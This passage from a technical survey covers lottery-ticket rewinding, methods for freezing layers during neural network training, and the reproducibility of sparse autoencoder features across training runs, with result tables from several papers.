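| ResNet-50 weights kept | Learning-rate rewinding, trained weights kept | Its mask and signs, new magnitudes | New method's mask and signs, new magnitudes |
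|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 75.11% | 73.20% | 74.65% |
| 14% | 74.58% | 71.94% | 73.65% |

The full network reached 75.26%, so the new method comes close with any random magnitudes. But training a sparse network this way takes a lot of compute, since finding the signs requires training the full network and then pruning it over many rounds.

### Using a mask with new starting weights

A mask may fail with fresh weights because the units are in a different order. If one unit detects vertical edges in one run, a different unit may do so in the next, and the old mask then removes the wrong connections. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* by training two full networks, A and B, from different starting weights. They paired units with similar activations, reordered A's mask to match B, and used it to train a sparse version of B, starting from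 B's weights early in its training.

The reordered mask did better than the unchanged one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Wider networks, whose units are easier to match, came closer to the original ticket's accuracy. On ImageNet, reordering raised accuracy by nearly 2 points at high sparsity but still left a significant gap, perhaps because the matching was inexact. Neither the reordered masks nor the original tickets worked well from step zero.

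Adnan and colleagues also measured how different the solutions were. For each method, they trained five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights removed. Disagreement is the share of images on which two networks give different answers, and the ensemble combines all five networks' predictions.

| Method | Average accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pruning runs | 91.09% | 93.25% | 9.3% |
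| Original mask and early weights | 91.15% | 91.43% | 3.5% |
| New early weights, reordered mask | 89.38% | 91.75% | 10.7% |
| New early weights, unchanged mask | 88.68% | 91.07% | 11.3% |

Networks rewound to the same early weights mostly learned the same solution again, so combining them brought little benefit. A reset draws new values so that training might find a better solution, whereas rewinding a pruned network helps it return to a solution that training has already found. If that solution is poor, rewinding to a point after training had settled into its region would probably lead back to it.

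It also explains an apparent conflict with the reinforcement learning experiments of Nikishin and colleagues, in which fresh random values worked about as well as the original ones. Those networks were not sparse, so they could relearn the task from almost any starting point. A network pruned to a few percent of its weights is much less able to recover from a bad start.

### Tickets in larger models

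*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes efficiency and scalability as open problems. Tickets were supposed to reduce the computation needed for training, but finding one by rewinding takes many times more training than the full network needs. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) proposes a faster search that trains the sparse network to behave like the full one. It still describes efficiently finding highly accurate tickets near initialization as an open problem.

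*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that pretrained language models, by contrast, contain many sparse subnetworks that suffice for reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. It also found that a random subset of parameters reliably works if it is large enough. This is consistent with the rewinding results, because pretraining has presumably already put the model in a good region of parameter space. It is weaker evidence about tickets in the original sense, which must learn everything from near-random weights.

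It is also unclear what a ticket preserves. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) argues that the exact weights may not be essential. It examines small networks that learn logical rules and represent features as patterns of positive and negative weights. In these networks, a winning ticket keeps the places where the early weights are already close to the patterns needed later, and where training has enough freedom to complete them. It is unknown whether this also describes large networks.

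### Rewinding one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, compared rewinding and resetting directly, without pruning. They replaced one layer's weights in a fully trained network with either their initial values or fresh random ones, then measured the network's accuracy without retraining.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's trained weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer to its initial values did the same, but resetting a later layer did little harm. Since both sets of values are random, the difference must come from the rest of the network, which trained alongside a layer that started from those initial values.

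Zhang and colleagues call layers that tolerate rewinding "ambient" and the others "critical". Later layers were more tolerant in wider networks, and layers were more sensitive when the task was harder. In VGG networks, the critical layers were mostly near the input. In ResNets, they were spread throughout the network, and many blocks tolerated even fresh random values, probably because each of these blocks has a connection that carries its input past it unchanged.

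On ImageNet, returning one such block of ResNet-152 to its initial values raised the error from 31.7% to 32.4% on average. In the smaller ResNet-50, the error rose from 34.7% to 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues also returned layers to their values from later epochs. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) applied this test to a ResNet-18 and likewise found that many parts of the network tolerated rewinding, but others were much more sensitive to it.

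Rewinding several layers together may harm a network even if rewinding each one alone does not, so testing layers separately could miss harmful combinations. When Zhang and colleagues returned all the ambient layers of a ResNet-152 to their initial values at once, the network performed poorly. Choosing layers more carefully allowed them to rewind about half the layers with much less damage.

In the MNIST network, how far a layer's weights had moved during training also had no obvious relation to whether the layer tolerated being reset to its initial values.

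## Freezing layers that have stopped changing

The early layers of a network often converge well before the later ones. Training them further uses compute but changes them little, so several methods freeze them partway through a run. A frozen layer can no longer improve, so deciding when to freeze it requires distinguishing a layer that has converged from one that has only temporarily stopped changing.

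### Layers often settle from the input upward

A layer's weights can keep changing while its outputs carry the same information. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore compared outputs. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) measures how similar a layer is at two points in training:

1. Run the same inputs through both versions of the layer and record every unit's outputs.
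2. In each version, find the combinations of units that vary most, and keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance.
3. Pair combinations from the two versions so that their outputs correlate as strongly as possible.
4. Average the correlations.

For example, suppose two units output $a$ and $b$ early in training, and $a+b$ and $a-b$ later. Both units have changed, but the similarity is 1 because the next layer can recover $a$ and $b$ by adding and subtracting. The second step removes directions that are mostly noise. In one layer of 512 units, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512.

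Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer throughout training with its final state. Layers near the input generally reached their final form first, except that the very top layers didn't follow this pattern. The result is consistent with the layerwise resets that keep early layers and retrain later ones.

Raghu and colleagues then tried Freeze Training, which freezes layer $l$ of $L$ after a fraction $l/L$ of the run. In a ten-layer network, the first layer trains for 10% of the run and the fifth for 50%. They report that this saved compute and improved generalization, like early stopping with a different stopping point for each layer.

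### How much compute freezing saves

A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass because it calculates two gradients for each layer. One is for the layer's weights. The other is for its inputs, and the layer before it needs this one to calculate its own gradients. If a forward pass through one layer costs 1, a training step on $L$ equal layers costs $3L$. Freezing the first half removes both gradients there, and storing that half's outputs for reuse (caching) also removes its forward pass:

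$$\frac{2\cdot L/2}{3L}=\frac13,\qquad \frac{L/2}{3L}=\frac16$$

Freezing the first half of the layers saves a third of the compute, and caching their outputs saves up to another sixth. Freezing the second half instead would save only a sixth, because gradients must still pass through it to reach the first half. This is a practical reason to freeze from the input upward, regardless of the order in which the layers stop changing.

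The savings begin only when the layers freeze. With ten equal layers, Freeze Training trains each layer for 55% of the run on average, so it skips 45% of the backward computation, or 30% of the total computation.

### A still layer may move again

SVCCA requires the finished network for comparison, so it can't be used during training to decide when to freeze a layer. It also measures how a layer behaved in ordinary training, which may not show what would have happened if the layer had been frozen.

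*Egeria* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tracked a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with a similar measure. The first of the network's three groups of layers was stable from about epoch 50 to epoch 90. It moved closer to its final state when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and again after another drop at epoch 150. Large updates had probably kept the weights bouncing around a good solution at a constant average distance, until smaller updates let them get closer.

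Freezing a layer too early reduces accuracy. When Wang and colleagues froze groups of layers at epoch 20 or 50, accuracy fell by up to nearly 2 percentage points.

Changes in later layers can also cause an earlier layer to start changing. Just after unit D is reset in the four-unit network, its incoming weights appear settled only because its outgoing weight is still zero. Freezing them then would leave them at their random starting values.

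### Fixed schedules

The simplest rule takes no measurements during training. Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, give each layer $i$ a stopping time $t_i$ and lower its learning rate smoothly to zero by then:

$$\alpha_i(t)=\tfrac12\,\alpha_i(0)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{t_i}\right)$$

Time $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the stopping times increase from the first layer to the last. Once a layer's learning rate reaches zero, training skips its backward pass. If the stopping times are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, the average layer trains for three quarters of the run, which saves a sixth of the compute if every layer requires the same amount. Another version cubes the stopping times, which gives later layers a larger share of the training.

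The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 depended on the kind of network:

| Network | Reduction in training time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Up to 20% | Up to 3% loss |
| Wide ResNet | 20% | No loss |
| VGG-16 | No useful gain | No improvement over ordinary training |

The 3% loss is a relative increase in test error, so an error rate of 20% would rise to at most 20.6%. DenseNets and ResNets have connections that skip past layers, while VGG has none. Brock and colleagues suggest that these connections may be important for the method.

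The ResNet experiment also compared FreezeOut with simply training for fewer epochs as a control, since 100 epochs with FreezeOut take about as long as 80 ordinary epochs. FreezeOut did better, and even had higher accuracy than ordinary training with the same number of epochs.

### AutoFreeze: a rule based on gradients

Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021), in *AutoFreeze*, wanted a rule that adapts to the task. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 12 blocks of layers, and checked its progress five times per epoch. Between checks, the program adds up each layer's gradients. If $\Delta_T$ is the sum for the latest interval, the layer's score is the relative change in the length of this sum:

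$$\eta=\frac{\big|\,\lVert\Delta_{T-1}\rVert-\lVert\Delta_T\rVert\,\big|}{\lVert\Delta_{T-1}\rVert}$$

The program works upward from the first unfrozen layer. It freezes a layer if its score is below the median score of all unfrozen layers, and stops at the first layer that doesn't meet this condition. Here is an invented example with five layers and a median score of 0.10.

| Layer | Previous length | Latest length | Score | Decision |
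|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.05 | Freeze |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.20 | Keep training |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.08 | Keep training, because layer 2 is still active |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.10 | Keep training |
| 5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.30 | Keep training |

The score shows whether the gradients are changing in size, not whether they are small. If layer 3's gradient length had stayed at 5.0, its score would have been zero even though its weights might still have been moving quickly. The median is also a relative threshold, so some layers will normally fall below it even at the start of training, when none has converged.

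These weaknesses matter less in fine-tuning, where the early layers start close to their final state. On larger datasets, AutoFreeze made fine-tuning 1.55 to 2.05 times as fast, with average accuracy within about 0.1 points of full fine-tuning.

Choosing the layers in advance worked much worse on MRPC, a small dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Freezing the first nine blocks throughout training doubled the speed but reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 76.5%. AutoFreeze reached 86.3% but was only 1.18 times as fast as full fine-tuning.

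### Egeria: a reference model and unfreezing

Wang and colleagues built Egeria to train networks from scratch as well as fine-tune them. During training, it copies the network, rounds the copy's weights to 8-bit integers, and runs the copy on spare CPUs as a reference model. It updates the copy regularly.

At each check, Egeria passes the same batch through both models and measures how much their activations differ in the first unfrozen group of layers. It calls this difference "plasticity", a use of the word unrelated to the ability to learn new tasks. Egeria then fits a straight line to the recent plasticity measurements. When the slope has stayed close to zero for enough checks (ten in one setup), it freezes the group and moves on to the next.

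Egeria doesn't freeze any layers during the initial rapid fall in the loss. If the learning rate later drops to a tenth of its value at the time of freezing, Egeria unfreezes all the layers. They can then freeze again after half as many checks as before.

Across seven models, Egeria reached the accuracy of ordinary training 19% to 43% faster. The speedup was 28% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues tuned AutoFreeze to run equally fast on this task, its accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

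### SmartFRZ: a learned predictor

In *SmartFRZ*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to decide when to freeze a layer. To create its training data, they trained a model once, then trained the same model again and compared each layer with its finished version from the first run. They labeled a layer as ready to freeze when the similarity levelled off.

The predictor takes as input the past values of 1,024 randomly chosen weights from a layer. An attention mechanism lets it give more importance to some of these values than others. Li and colleagues trained the predictor once, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and then applied it to other networks and datasets.

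SmartFRZ can freeze layers in any order. In one ResNet-50, layer 30 settled before layers 10 and 20. But freezing a layer while an earlier one is still training saves only a third of its training computation, because gradients still have to pass through it.

The differences between methods were larger when training from scratch than when fine-tuning. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet.

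| Method | Accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No freezing | 76.89% | 780 |
| Fixed linear schedule | 75.45% | 626 |
| AutoFreeze | 74.06% | 682 |
| SmartFRZ | 76.80% | 621 |

This comparison favors SmartFRZ because its predictor was trained on the same kind of network and the same dataset, while AutoFreeze was designed for fine-tuning. In fine-tuning tests on other networks and datasets, Li and colleagues found that SmartFRZ usually stayed within about 0.3 points of full training.

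### Freezing to a compute budget

In *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2022) present SpFDE, a method for sparse training, in which most weights are zero from the start and the program regularly changes which ones are nonzero. They found that the pattern of nonzero weights also tends to settle earlier in layers closer to the input. SpFDE calculates when freezing must begin to meet a target amount of compute, then freezes about two thirds of the layers, one block at a time.

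Yuan and colleagues also tried schedules that unfreeze layers or alternate between freezing and training. For the same compute, freezing each layer once and leaving it frozen gave the best accuracy. This seems to conflict with Egeria's approach, but SpFDE lowers each block's learning rate smoothly before freezing it, so the block has no later drop in the rate to benefit from.

On ImageNet with 80% of weights set to zero, SpFDE reached 75.75% accuracy using 28% less compute than the sparse training method it builds on, which reached 75.70%. Some of this saving comes from leaving out 15% of the training images at any one time, so the 28% figure doesn't measure the benefit of freezing alone.

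### Why caching is difficult

A frozen layer always gives the same output for the same input. If all the layers before it are frozen too, the program can store this output and skip the forward pass through all of these layers in later epochs. Caching saves time only when reading the stored output is faster than recalculating it. In the BERT experiments, reading a batch from disk took about 25 milliseconds and a forward pass through one block took 11, so at least three blocks had to be frozen for caching to help. Liu and colleagues report that caching raised the largest speedup from 2.05 to 2.55 times.

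Image classifiers pose another problem, because a stored output matches only one version of an image, and training usually flips or crops the image differently each time. Egeria keeps that version fixed across epochs, and Wang and colleagues say this does not reduce accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, found instead that accuracy fell significantly when the stored outputs were not augmented.

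Flipping the stored output isn't equivalent to flipping the image. Suppose a filter responds to edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right. Flipping the image reverses such an edge, so the filter no longer responds to it, whereas flipping the stored output keeps the response and moves it to the other side.

Yang and colleagues therefore store a second version of the outputs that differ most between the two kinds of flipping. They also compress the stored data, because it can take up far more space than the images. After the first residual block of a ResNet-50, the output for one image is 21.3 times as large as the image.

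The table shows accuracy, with the compute saved relative to ordinary training in brackets.

| Training | No freezing | FreezeOut schedule | With caching and improved augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 82.60% | 82.35% (33%) | 82.43% (49%) |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 from scratch | 74.62% | 73.76% (19%) | 73.61% (28%) |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet from scratch | 64.89% | 64.08% (28%) | 63.42% (42%) |

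Caching increases the compute savings from freezing by about half, as expected from the calculation. But training needed much less memory and was still slightly slower overall, because decompressing the data on a CPU took so long. Yang and colleagues expect faster compression to help.

### Does freezing improve the final solution?

Most of these methods are meant to match the results of ordinary training with less computation. The Freeze Training results suggest that freezing could also improve the solution by preventing early layers from overfitting, but there is little evidence that it does so reliably. Brock and colleagues consider the occasional small gains on DenseNets insignificant.

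FreezeOut's accuracy improvement on Wide ResNets probably comes almost entirely from lowering the learning rate earlier in some layers than in others, not from freezing itself. The method stops updating a layer only after that layer's learning rate has reached zero, when its weights would have stayed the same anyway. The same schedule without freezing should therefore give nearly the same accuracy, but training would be slower.

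The accuracy losses are clearer, especially when training from scratch. Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points in Yang and colleagues' experiments, even though FreezeOut's gradual schedule gave each layer time to settle. A layer that has stopped improving under the current conditions may still contribute to a better network later.

### Recent results on language models

Recent work on language models mostly freezes parts of an already pretrained model. Large models are often split across several GPUs, which makes the savings from freezing harder to achieve. According to *Balanced and Elastic End-to-end Training of Dynamic LLMs* (2025), uneven freezing leaves some processors with less work than others. Those processors may then sit idle until the rest finish.

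*TimelyFreeze* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how long each GPU takes and calculating where freezing would shorten the whole training step. At each step, it skips updates for a random selection of the weights in those places. The table shows results for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with one common GPU schedule.

| Method | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Increase in training speed |
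|---|---|---|
| No freezing | 54.63% | – |
| AutoFreeze | 53.99% | 28% |
| TimelyFreeze, random weights | 54.79% | 36% |
| TimelyFreeze, weights that seem settled | 54.82% | 37% |

The rule in the last row selects weights whose updates largely cancel out. It did almost no better than random selection, so finding settled weights seems to have mattered little here. But TimelyFreeze freezes weights only temporarily, so they can still change at other steps. The model also scored 50.81% before fine-tuning, which leaves little room for differences between methods. Cho and colleagues did not test pretraining from scratch.

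The usual order of freezing may also be wrong for some language tasks. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on Chinese text. On C-Eval, a multiple-choice test in Chinese, the model scored 25.4% with the first half frozen, 26.6% with nothing frozen and 29.4% with the second half frozen. Guessing would give about 25%, so these scores are weak evidence about which half is better to freeze. Freezing the second half also saves less compute than freezing the first.

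In fine-tuning, freezing can instead be used to protect abilities the model already has. Fixing a unit's weights isn't enough, because its output still changes when earlier layers change its inputs. A frozen feature in a sparse autoencoder largely avoids this problem, since the model that supplies its inputs is fixed. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested this on a small image network by cutting the connections from trainable units to frozen ones. With 70% of units frozen, choosing them by a score based on each unit's contribution preserved much more of the old ability than choosing them at random. Without the cuts, it preserved less than random choice.

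In a transformer, the layers share a running representation, so such cuts are impractical. Aguilar instead freezes the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and some of the weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The score for the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$ estimates how much an update would disturb the model:

$$\pi_{ij}=r_i^2\;\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

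Here $x_j$ is the input, and $r_i$ measures how strongly the unit's output affects what follows. The method freezes the weights with the highest scores, whether or not they have stopped changing.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 150 invented facts with a high learning rate, which puts its existing abilities at risk. The table shows the model's lowest accuracy on three older multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%.

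| Frozen weights | Accuracy on older tests | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.7% | – |
| None | 26.3% | 98.8% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| Attention and the highest-scoring 35% | 50.2% | 99.0% |

Freezing gave a better final model here because it preserved old abilities without reducing what the model learned. A score based on squared gradients did about as well (51.1%), so the advantage over random selection doesn't depend on Aguilar's exact formula.

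## Measuring which dictionary features recur across training runs

Freezing methods usually test whether a layer has converged by comparing it with itself at another point in the same run. A stricter test for a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is whether it also appears in runs that started from different random weights. This is harder to measure because each run stores its features in a different order and no two features are exactly equal.

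### Matching features between two runs

The usual comparison is the cosine similarity between decoder vectors, since a feature's decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Suppose that runs A and B each learn three features, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

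Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and A3 is paired with B2. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, all three features in A count as recurring. If we start from B instead, only B1 and B2 have a match, so the result depends on which run we start from.

One-to-one matching uses every feature once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here the best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B3, and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.80. Only A1 and A3 pass the threshold, because A2's best match, B1, is already paired with A1.

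In practice, the choice of method makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found about the same share of recurring features with either method. Gerasimov and colleagues found a 97.8% overlap between the sets of features that the two methods matched.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. But vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other captures only about half of its squared length.

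With more than two runs, one can estimate a reappearance probability for each feature. If $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector and $d_j^{(k)}$ are the decoder vectors of run $k$, the estimate from $N$ other runs is

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big]$$

A feature with a match in three of four other runs gets a recurrence score of 0.75. Estimates from few runs are rough. With only two other runs, a feature that recurs half the time has a one in four chance of appearing in both and looking perfectly stable.

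### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose match features once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same feature, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Under this strict rule, their 131,000-feature SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M (a small language model built for research), shared 42%.

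They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. The dictionary must therefore mix features that recur often with features that hardly ever do.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this mixture with 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens. They matched one run's features to those of the other 95 runs by finding the nearest decoder vectors. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. This is much higher than 42%, but the matching rule is looser because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionary is half the size.

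A feature is unstable if it recurs in at most 5% of the other runs, which here means at most four matches, and stable if it recurs in at least 95%. The next table compares types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
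| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch rather than within each token. HierarchicalTopK is trained to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

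Allowing more active features in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but makes more features unstable. ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct worst. But JumpReLU matches the best TopK SAE's explained variance with a third as many unstable features, although it uses slightly more active features per token.

Findings on ReLU SAEs conflict somewhat. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, ahead of ReLU. Their ReLU SAE had more features that were almost never active, which lowered its average consistency. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, also mention different numbers of dead features as a possible reason for the conflict.

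The share of unstable features varies even more between models and layers. For TopK SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that it was 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, 21.9% in an early layer of GPT-2, and 46.8% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features. The roughly 8% that remained unstable after 10 billion training tokens in their main setting therefore does not apply to every model and layer.

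### What the unstable features contribute

Setting the activations of unstable features to zero does little damage to the reconstruction, even when four are zeroed for each stable feature in the comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. It more than compensates, since on average four unstable features are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature.

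They also fed the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2. Removing many unstable features made its next-word predictions only slightly worse, while removing far fewer stable features made them much worse. These results are averages over random selections of features, so they could hide a few unstable features that matter a lot.

According to automatically written explanations, unstable features responded mostly to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable features responded more often to phrases and grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

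However, a feature that fails to recur may still be meaningful. One feature that Paulo and Belrose examined responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the feature matched with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A single run probably misses many such features.

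A feature can also have a good explanation without reflecting anything the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their SAE training procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had high explanation scores. But the stable share fell sharply and most features became unstable, across a wide range of matching thresholds. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, likewise conclude that high average explanation scores are not enough, and recommend routinely checking against random baselines.

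This control shows that recurrence, measured over the whole dictionary, can distinguish a trained model from a random one, but an individual feature may recur even if the model doesn't use it.

### Reconstruction converges first

Features can keep changing after reconstruction error levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Bright Liu trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20. At that point, features from different runs were no more similar than random vectors, but their average best-match cosine similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and eventually reached 0.73.

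Such figures need a random baseline, because the best match among many random directions is always well above zero. In this model's 128 dimensions, the baseline is about 0.30, so 0.73 is 2.44 times chance. On one layer of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance when trained for long enough. Larger dictionaries had seemed less reproducible only because their training stopped too early.

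*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar across runs, but the timing of the features' activity and their effects became consistent more slowly.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap when varying the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were only modestly worse. The features, however, were very different, as the results for Gemma 2 2B show. "Same partner" means that encoder and decoder matching agree, and "shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

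| Tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Freezing features as soon as the reconstruction error levels off would stop many of them from changing long before they become reproducible across training runs. Resetting every feature that doesn't yet recur would be just as premature.

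### Predicting stability from a single run

Training extra SAEs to find the unstable features takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether one run contains enough information to identify them. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and labeled a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded features with a match in only one other run, which makes the task somewhat easier.

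They then fitted a logistic regression to six statistics from a single run. Its AUROC was 0.869, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows each statistic's AUROC on its own and how much the full predictor's AUROC drops without it.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
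| Increase in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average activation when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Activation frequency only weakly predicts whether a feature recurs across training runs. Song and colleagues found that the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. But those two groups contain only 160 of about 16,000 features, and the differences among the rest are much smaller. A method that resets features because they are rare would therefore often reset the wrong ones.

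Neighbor crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected isolated features to be more stable, reasoning that every run would have to find a direction that nothing else can replace, whereas different runs could divide up a crowded region in many ways.

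One possible explanation is that crowded regions represent important concepts, to which every run devotes many features. Another is that a feature in a crowded region passes the threshold too easily, because another run is likely to have a feature nearby even if it isn't the same one. The second explanation would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' view, supported by a synthetic example, that runs often divide the same low-dimensional region differently.

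To distinguish between the two explanations, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions (0.95, against 0.87 in the least crowded). Most matches therefore seem to be real, which favors the first explanation but doesn't establish why features would cluster around important concepts.

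The predictor also works on other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for a predictor trained on Pythia-160M itself. On GPT-2, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because one statistic varied 142 times as much there and dominated the result. Rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised the score to 0.772 and requires no extra runs.

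The predictor transferred less well between stages of training. When fitted at 50 million tokens, it scored 0.937 at that stage but 0.697 at a billion tokens. The population of features had changed by then, with 15% of the labeled features stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at a billion.

This is a serious problem for resetting unstable features during training. If the features that were stable early on remained so, roughly 70% of those labeled unstable at 50 million tokens would have become stable by a billion. Even a perfect test of stability at that early point would therefore mostly flag features that only needed more time. A reset rule needs to predict from early statistics which features will still be unstable at the end. Lim and colleagues did not test this, because they applied the early predictor to statistics from the end of training.

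### When agreement is misleading

Two runs can also agree because they started with something in common. The clearest case is the archetypal SAE, which restricts every decoder vector to a weighted average of fixed reference points, plus a small allowed deviation. The reference points are usually the centers of k-means clusters in the activations. According to the 2025 paper that introduced the method, it made dictionaries more stable.

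Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs in those experiments began with the same dictionary. Ignoring the small deviation, the decoder is $D=WC$, where $C$ contains the reference points and $W$ the weights. Each run used the same $C$ and initialized $W$ to the identity matrix, so $D=C$ and the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training.

They separated the effect of the restriction from the effect of the shared start. The distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries. $R^2$ measures reconstruction quality.

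| SAE | Image model, distance | Image model, $R^2$ | Language model, distance | Language model, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

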